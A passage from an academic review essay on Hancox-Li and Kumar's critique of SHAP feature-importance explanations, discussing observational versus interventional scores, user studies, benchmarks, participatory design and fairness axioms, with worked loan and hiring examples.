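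This result was almost guaranteed, because the test came close to comparing the interventional scores with themselves. Chen and colleagues measured risk in log odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its features. For such a model, a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount by which the log odds change when that feature alone moves to its average.

Hancox-Li and Kumar instead object to the test because most applicants can't change one feature without changing others. They also take Chen and colleagues' conclusion that explanations should usually be true to the model as a sign that the researchers put the model ahead of the people it affects. Their objection to the test is good, although they couldn't check how correlated the loan data were because the dataset was no longer public. The broader charge is harder to defend, since Chen and colleagues mainly argued that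 the right choice depends on the application, which is closer to contextual thinking than anything in the axiomatic papers.

More importantly, the objection doesn't favor observational scores. Suppose x₁ is income and x₂ is years of schooling, in standardized units, and that an extra unit of schooling raises income by 0.8 units. An applicant who gets more schooling will get a higher prediction. Now suppose instead that x₂ is the price of the applicant's car, and that people with higher incomes buy more expensive cars. Buying a more expensive car doesn't change the applicant's income or the prediction. The correlation is 0.8 in both cases, so the observational scores are 0.6 and 0.4 in both, and the applicant can't tell from them whether raising x₂ would raise the prediction.

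Interventional scores don't help here either. Janzing and colleagues distinguished a person's real circumstances from the numbers entered into the algorithm. They defended interventional scores only as a description of what happens when those numbers change, and made no claim about causes outside the computer. The score of 0 for schooling is correct in that sense, but it would badly mislead an applicant who took it as career advice.

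To find out what would happen if the applicant changed something, you need a causal model of the applicant's situation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes building one into the scores. In the schooling case this gives 0.6 for income and 0.4 for schooling, and in the car case it gives 1 and 0. But the gain from another unit of schooling is 0.8, not 0.4, so an applicant would do better to use the causal model directly. Somebody also has to supply that model. Hancox-Li and Kumar's emphasis on the knowledge of the people affected is most convincing here, because an applicant who can earn more only by changing employers knows a causal fact that may be missing from the lender's data.

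Observational scores can also mislead scientists, who were supposed to benefit from them. Chen and colleagues' evidence for this benefit was an experiment with gene measurements from leukemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40. Their model tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational scores spread the credit across the group and so recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did. But interventional scores worked about as well when they trained a different kind of model that spreads the weight itself. Training that model took seconds, whereas calculating the observational scores took six hours.

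Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which spreading the credit goes wrong. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their made-up formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 units and a diabetic patient who ate none. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, so the observational score counts carbohydrates as evidence against the disease. A researcher could easily conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's causal version gives breakfast no importance, but it too depends on knowing what causes what.

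The dispute was still open in 2026. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the view that both kinds of score are useful. In February 2026, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) said the observational version had become standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) noted that the most commonly used software packages compute the interventional one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) supplies confidence intervals for observational scores. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) and called the way of filling in missing features "often the most consequential modelling choice" for Shapley-based scores. They want researchers to report which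 way they used. Hancox-Li and Kumar asked for much the same disclosure, though Sarpong and Commey came to it through the mathematics alone.

### Ready-made software

Many SHAP users never make this choice themselves. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, TreeSHAP, a widely used version for tree-based models, offers more than one way of filling in features, and recent releases use the interventional one by default. A data scientist who runs the default on the model f = x₁ will get a chart with bars of 1 and 0, and those numbers don't show that another reputable method would have given 0.6 and 0.4.

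Hancox-Li and Kumar call the value behind such packages computational modularity, which means hiding the details behind an interface that works the same way everywhere. They acknowledge that programmers consider this good design, and for most software it is. Few people need to know how a spreadsheet sorts a column, because everyone agrees on what a sorted column looks like. But experts disagree about what a feature importance method should output, so a package that hides the details also hides the disagreement.

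Their evidence that this does harm comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020), a study of how data scientists use two ready-made tools, the SHAP package and a set of generalized additive models from the InterpretML package. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, so users can look at the curves directly. The researchers interviewed 6 data scientists about problems that come up in their everyday work, watched 11 try to find such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197 to see how widely the results held. As Hancox-Li and Kumar summarize the findings, many of the data scientists trusted the charts but couldn't describe what they showed, and SHAP did little to help them notice obvious problems in the data.

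This is good evidence of misplaced trust, but weaker evidence that easy software caused it, because both tools were easy to use and the researchers didn't compare them with a laborious one. People might trust a chart just as much, or more, after spending a week programming it. Disputed choices about missing features also can't fully explain the misplaced trust, since the curves of an additive model don't involve such choices.

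The study appeared in April 2020, so it doesn't cover how data scientists work with current packages. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested the people who receive explanations. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The participants saw a model's risk score, either alone or with an explanation based on one of eight versions of Shapley values. The layout was always the same, so only the content of the explanations differed.

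None of the eight versions made the participants reliably more accurate, but several made them more confident. With observational scores, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times what they were without an explanation. With ordinary interventional scores, they were 1.11 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared each version with no explanation rather than with the other versions, so the difference between observational and interventional scores is only suggestive. If that difference is real, a programmer who picks the default setting also affects how confident analysts are when they call a transaction fraudulent, without making them more accurate.

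## What the authors recommend and how researchers have responded

Hancox-Li and Kumar finish with six recommendations, many of which they think apply to machine learning in general:

- Involve marginalized people in designing explanations.
- Evaluate explanations in the context where people will use them.
- Design explanations that reveal their own limits and allow several readings.
- Question how researchers define the problem of explanation.
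- Use mathematical formalisms critically.
- Let people interact with explanations.

According to Arthur's interview with Kumar, the paper won the best paper award at FAccT 2021. But much of the most similar later work does not cite it, so that work is parallel to the paper rather than a response to it.

### The usual recipe

Hancox-Li and Kumar describe a pattern that many papers on explanation follow. Researchers propose a new method, show by proof or experiment that it has certain desirable properties, then apply it to a few datasets and check that the explanations "make sense." Some also run a user study, whose participants often come from a survey site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and judge the explanations with little idea of what the predictions are for.

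Suppose researchers tested an explanation of the loan model in this way by showing volunteers the first applicant's scores and asking them to guess the lender's decision. Most would probably guess a rejection, and the explanation would pass. But the applicant already knows about the rejection and wants to know what to do next, and the study wouldn't test whether the scores help with that.

Hancox-Li and Kumar would rather test explanations on people with real problems, using real and new data. They particularly recommend studies with groups that algorithms marginalize, because these may reveal harms that more privileged people overlook. They also point out that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. SHAP did little to help the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, but SHAP's creators found in another user study that its explanations matched human intuition.

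Hancox-Li and Kumar see the number of papers that follow one recipe as a sign that researchers share a narrow idea of the problem. They give examples of other approaches. Some researchers have improved machine-learning systems by changing only the user interface. Others built models together with the people who would use them, and got rules that were easier to explain and generalized better. In the loan case, the most useful thing a lender could offer may be a way to report that a debt in the file belongs to a former spouse, which no feature importance method provides.

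### The case for benchmarks

Hancox-Li and Kumar say that researchers should use benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods, "with extreme caution" or avoid them. They worry that a few fixed tests would push new methods in a few directions and favor some people's goals over others'.

For example, suppose data scientists using method A find 90 percent of the errors in a dataset, but only 50 percent of rejected loan applicants who read its explanations pick a change that would get them the loan. For method B, the figures are 66 and 70 percent. A benchmark that averages the two tasks would rank A higher, at 70 to B's 68, and the applicants would get the worse explanation.

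The obvious objection is that bad explanations are hard to reject without shared tests. If a method fails in one setting, its creators can always reply that they designed it for another. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, call for standardized benchmarks and think that researchers could assemble a suite within one to two years. User studies alone aren't enough to identify bad explanations. In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several kinds of explanation made people more confident without making them reliably more accurate. By contrast, giving several methods the same tasks allowed Bilodeau and colleagues to discover that SHAP often did little better than guessing.

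The best reply is that those tasks had definite questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Researchers can share a test of that kind without claiming that it finds the best explanation for every purpose. But accepted tests can give conflicting results, as Shanklin and colleagues found, so a single overall ranking would partly depend on who picked the tests. The advice to avoid benchmarks therefore goes too far, though the caution is reasonable. Researchers can keep benchmarks if they report each task separately and include tasks that matter to decision subjects, the people a model helps make decisions about.

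### Who takes part

Hancox-Li and Kumar think participation matters most when an algorithm allocates something like housing or health care, because its designers are unlikely to have lived like the people it affects. They quote Shaowen Bardzell, a human-computer interaction researcher who argued that one knower can't simply replace another. They suggest extending participatory methods from the design of algorithms to the design of explanations, but warn that participation won't solve every problem. They don't give an example of an explanation designed with help from the people an algorithm affects.

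In parallel work, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) give a much more detailed argument in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*. They reject the idea that technical specialists can detect and interpret a model's biases largely alone, leaving everyone else to decide afterwards whether those biases are wrong.

To illustrate the danger, Hancox-Li and Kumar simulated a company's hiring with 120 job applications that had five features: teamwork skills, relevant experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. They trained a neural network on the hiring decisions and explained it with SHAP. When they averaged the sizes of the SHAP scores over all applicants, night shifts and experience were the most important features, while gender and race seemed to play only a minor role. Gender and race also got small scores in a second model trained on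 data without gender or race bias. A team of specialists would therefore have a good excuse to dismiss the small scores as noise and declare the first model unbiased.

Huang and colleagues had deliberately given the model a strong bias against Black women. It rejected all 10 of them, compared with an average rejection rate of 72 percent, although their average qualifications were the same as those of the other groups. The model was neutral toward Black men, white women and white men.

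Suppose a simpler model subtracts 24 points from Black women's scores, and race and gender have no other effect. Among the 120 applicants in the table below, the average penalty is 2 points. For a Black woman, learning her gender first raises the expected penalty from 2 to 6, because a quarter of the applicants are Black. Learning her gender after her race raises it from 8 to 24. The average of those two increases, 4 and 16, is 10, so her gender gets a score of −10.

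| Group | Applicants | Score for gender | Score for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | −10 | −12 |
| Black men | 20 | +5 | −3 |
| White women | 30 | −2 | +4 |
| White men | 60 | +1 | +1 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 120 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

If every applicant also gained or lost 6 points for experience, experience would look twice as important as race.

Huang and colleagues blame three features of the analysis. Separate scores can't show that race and gender matter only in combination. SHAP also includes many comparisons that show no difference, such as between a white man and a white woman, which lowers the scores. Finally, averaging dilutes a harm that falls on a small group. Averaging is the main problem in the simpler model, where a Black woman's own scores add up to −22, nearly the whole penalty.

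Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging is common among SHAP's users but is not part of SHAP itself. They propose averaging within each combination of race and gender instead. When they did this, the scores for race and gender were much higher among Black women than in the whole pool. They add that conclusive proof would need a method that changes race and gender together.

The simulation is good evidence that specialists can miss a severe bias while following normal practice, but weaker evidence for participation. In Huang and colleagues' story, the specialists find the bias after learning the history of intersectionality, the idea that inequalities of race and gender, among others, combine. That history includes a 1976 case in which a court dismissed a discrimination claim against General Motors, which had fired every Black woman at its St. Louis assembly plant. The judge reasoned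 that the company still employed women, who were white, and Black people, who were men. A specialist can learn this history from a book. Anyone who thought to count rejections by race and gender together could have noticed the pattern without SHAP.

Huang and colleagues reply that many biases are not well known outside the groups that suffer them. That is plausible, and it is the best argument for asking those groups. But researchers can't test this claim with a simulation in which they planted a well-known bias.

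### Charts that admit their limits

Hancox-Li and Kumar recommend seamful design, which shows users a system's limits and the joins between its parts, to counter data scientists' excessive trust in charts. Among other things, they suggest blocking the most obvious reading of a chart when that reading is misleading. For classification models, SHAP displays its scores in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. A score of +1 raises a 50 percent chance to 73 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 98 percent. The bars are the same length in both cases, so a reader who thinks in probabilities will misread at least one.

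They also suggest presenting the scores of strongly correlated features as less certain. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the interventional scores were 1 and 0, and the observational scores were 0.6 and 0.4. A seamful chart could make the first bar fade out between 0.6 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.4. The data scientist would then see that reputable methods give different scores.

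Some of their other ideas are less practical. They mention a display, meant to invite reflection, that used the changing shape of a plant to represent how much email of each kind someone received. A rejected loan applicant is unlikely to want an explanation in this form.

Hancox-Li and Kumar's suggestions about interaction are easier to apply. Most methods return a fixed chart or a list of numbers. They prefer systems like Gamut, an interactive tool for exploring models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Gamut's users found it helpful and wanted to try it on their own data. Hancox-Li and Kumar would go further and let users help design the explanation method. Even a basic interactive tool would help the first loan applicant, who could try the change of employer and see the score fall.

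Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), again parallel work, draws on the philosophy of science to examine the limits of explanations. It focuses on idealization, the deliberate distortion of reality in a model. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted, which is false but makes almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while those from farms traveled much farther. That simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modelers later removed it.

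So an explanation that distorts the model is bad only if it distorts something that matters for its purpose. This usefully refines Hancox-Li and Kumar's complaint that additivity puts a mathematical ideal ahead of real complexity, though they too accept that the ideal suits some purposes.

One of several tests Sullivan proposes is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. The explanation of the invented admissions model in *Shapley Residuals* fails this test. The rejected woman's gender scored 0, but replacing it with its average value raises the model's output from 0 to 1, so she is admitted. Sullivan knew of no experiment applying this test to SHAP, and inferred the risk of failure from other evidence, such as researchers' success in making SHAP hide the most important feature.

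Sullivan also considers using several explanation methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Hancox-Li and Kumar similarly imagine an interface that would present several accounts of a model and help users see the differences. But somebody has to decide how to weigh accounts that conflict, and Sullivan cites research suggesting that multiple explanations can confuse and overload people. The approach may therefore be useful only to engineers auditing a model, who might otherwise trust one chart too much. An applicant shown several explanations may give up on understanding them.

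### Using formalisms critically

Hancox-Li and Kumar ask researchers to state a framework's idealizations and consider what it leaves out. They don't want to abandon mathematics, since explaining a formally defined algorithm requires some.

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recall an assignment from a data science course they took, on predicting insurance risk from medical records. It required students to delete people whose data were too far from the norm, and the three realized that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. The recollections of three graduate students don't show how common such assignments are. But a test on the remaining records would never reveal how badly the model worked for the deleted people.

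Popoola and Sheppard take almost the opposite approach to Hancox-Li and Kumar and write fairness itself as a set of axioms. Theirs is also parallel work. Their basic principle is that among people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task, the distribution of explanations should be the same for every protected group, such as each race or gender. They derive five axioms:

- Similar people get similar explanations, whatever their group.
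- A person's explanation stays about the same if only the protected feature changes.
- The overall distribution of explanations doesn't vary systematically between groups.
- Acting on an explanation costs about the same in every group.
- People in every group are equally able to understand, contest and act on their explanations.

The simpler hiring model violates the second axiom. Changing only a Black woman's race to white moves her gender score from −10 to −2 and her race score from −12 to +4. Checking an axiom can therefore reveal the bias that the averages hid, which is a reason against distrusting axioms in general.

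But an accurate explanation of a biased model has to differ between groups. Forcing the hiring model's explanations to be the same for everyone would hide the bias. The second axiom is a sensible test of a model and its explanations together, but it is dangerous to apply it to the explanations alone. Popoola and Sheppard warn that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its explanations are fair, because a company could build a model that behaves well only on the cases an auditor checks. They also say that no existing metric captures the fifth axiom and that measuring it requires studies with people, which is close to Hancox-Li and Kumar's view.

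The values a formalism carries can also be hard to identify. In another parallel study, *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) sort methods by their assumptions about whether explanations exist and how people can know them. They classify Integrated Gradients as postmodern because it explains an input only in relation to a reference point, or baseline. Hancox-Li and Kumar treat the same method as an example of the search for universal principles because its creators justified it with axioms. Both descriptions are fair, since the rules are the same for everyone but the answers depend on the baseline. A critic who emphasizes only one description can make the method look dogmatic or relativist.

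### Whether the advice needs feminist epistemology

Researchers in human-computer interaction had already given much of this advice. Hancox-Li and Kumar acknowledge that their proposals "mirror recent calls" for more human-centered machine learning. Seamful design came from designers, and Gamut was presented at a conference on human-computer interaction. A skeptic could reasonably ask what the philosophy adds to this earlier work.

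Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) give the best response in their workshop paper *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, which cites Hancox-Li and Kumar and builds on the same philosophy. They agree that human-centered research on explainable AI overlaps with feminist epistemology, because it already attends to context, values and users' critical judgment. In their view, feminism adds a commitment to social justice. They say designers should ask who benefits from an explanation, who will be able to use it and what it leaves unexplained, and should try to reduce inequality rather than merely notice it. Their term "response-ability" means people's capacity to evaluate an AI system and respond to it.

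The loan case partly supports Hancox-Li and Kumar. The lender's data scientist uses the SHAP package, and a study could make it much better for that person without anyone talking to an applicant. Some researchers in human-computer interaction do study the people whom systems affect, but making a tool work well for its users doesn't require it. The field's development also included some feminist work, such as Bardzell's 2010 agenda for feminist human-computer interaction.

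The objection is therefore strongest against the advice on charts and interactive tools, which someone might have given after watching people misread a bar chart. It is weaker against the advice on whom to involve, but even there, the commitment to justice is a moral premise, which a lender could get from discrimination law or ordinary decency without any theory of knowledge. The epistemology's distinctive contribution is the claim that affected people may know things the designers don't, and that claim needs evidence from particular cases.

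Klumbytė and colleagues leave open whether their principles can become concrete methods and whether for-profit companies would adopt them. They expect feminist explainable AI to resist scaling up and to focus on particular cases, which would be expensive for a lender with thousands of applicants. Popoola and Sheppard list standards for involving affected communities as an open problem, which they rate as highly tractable but low in urgency.
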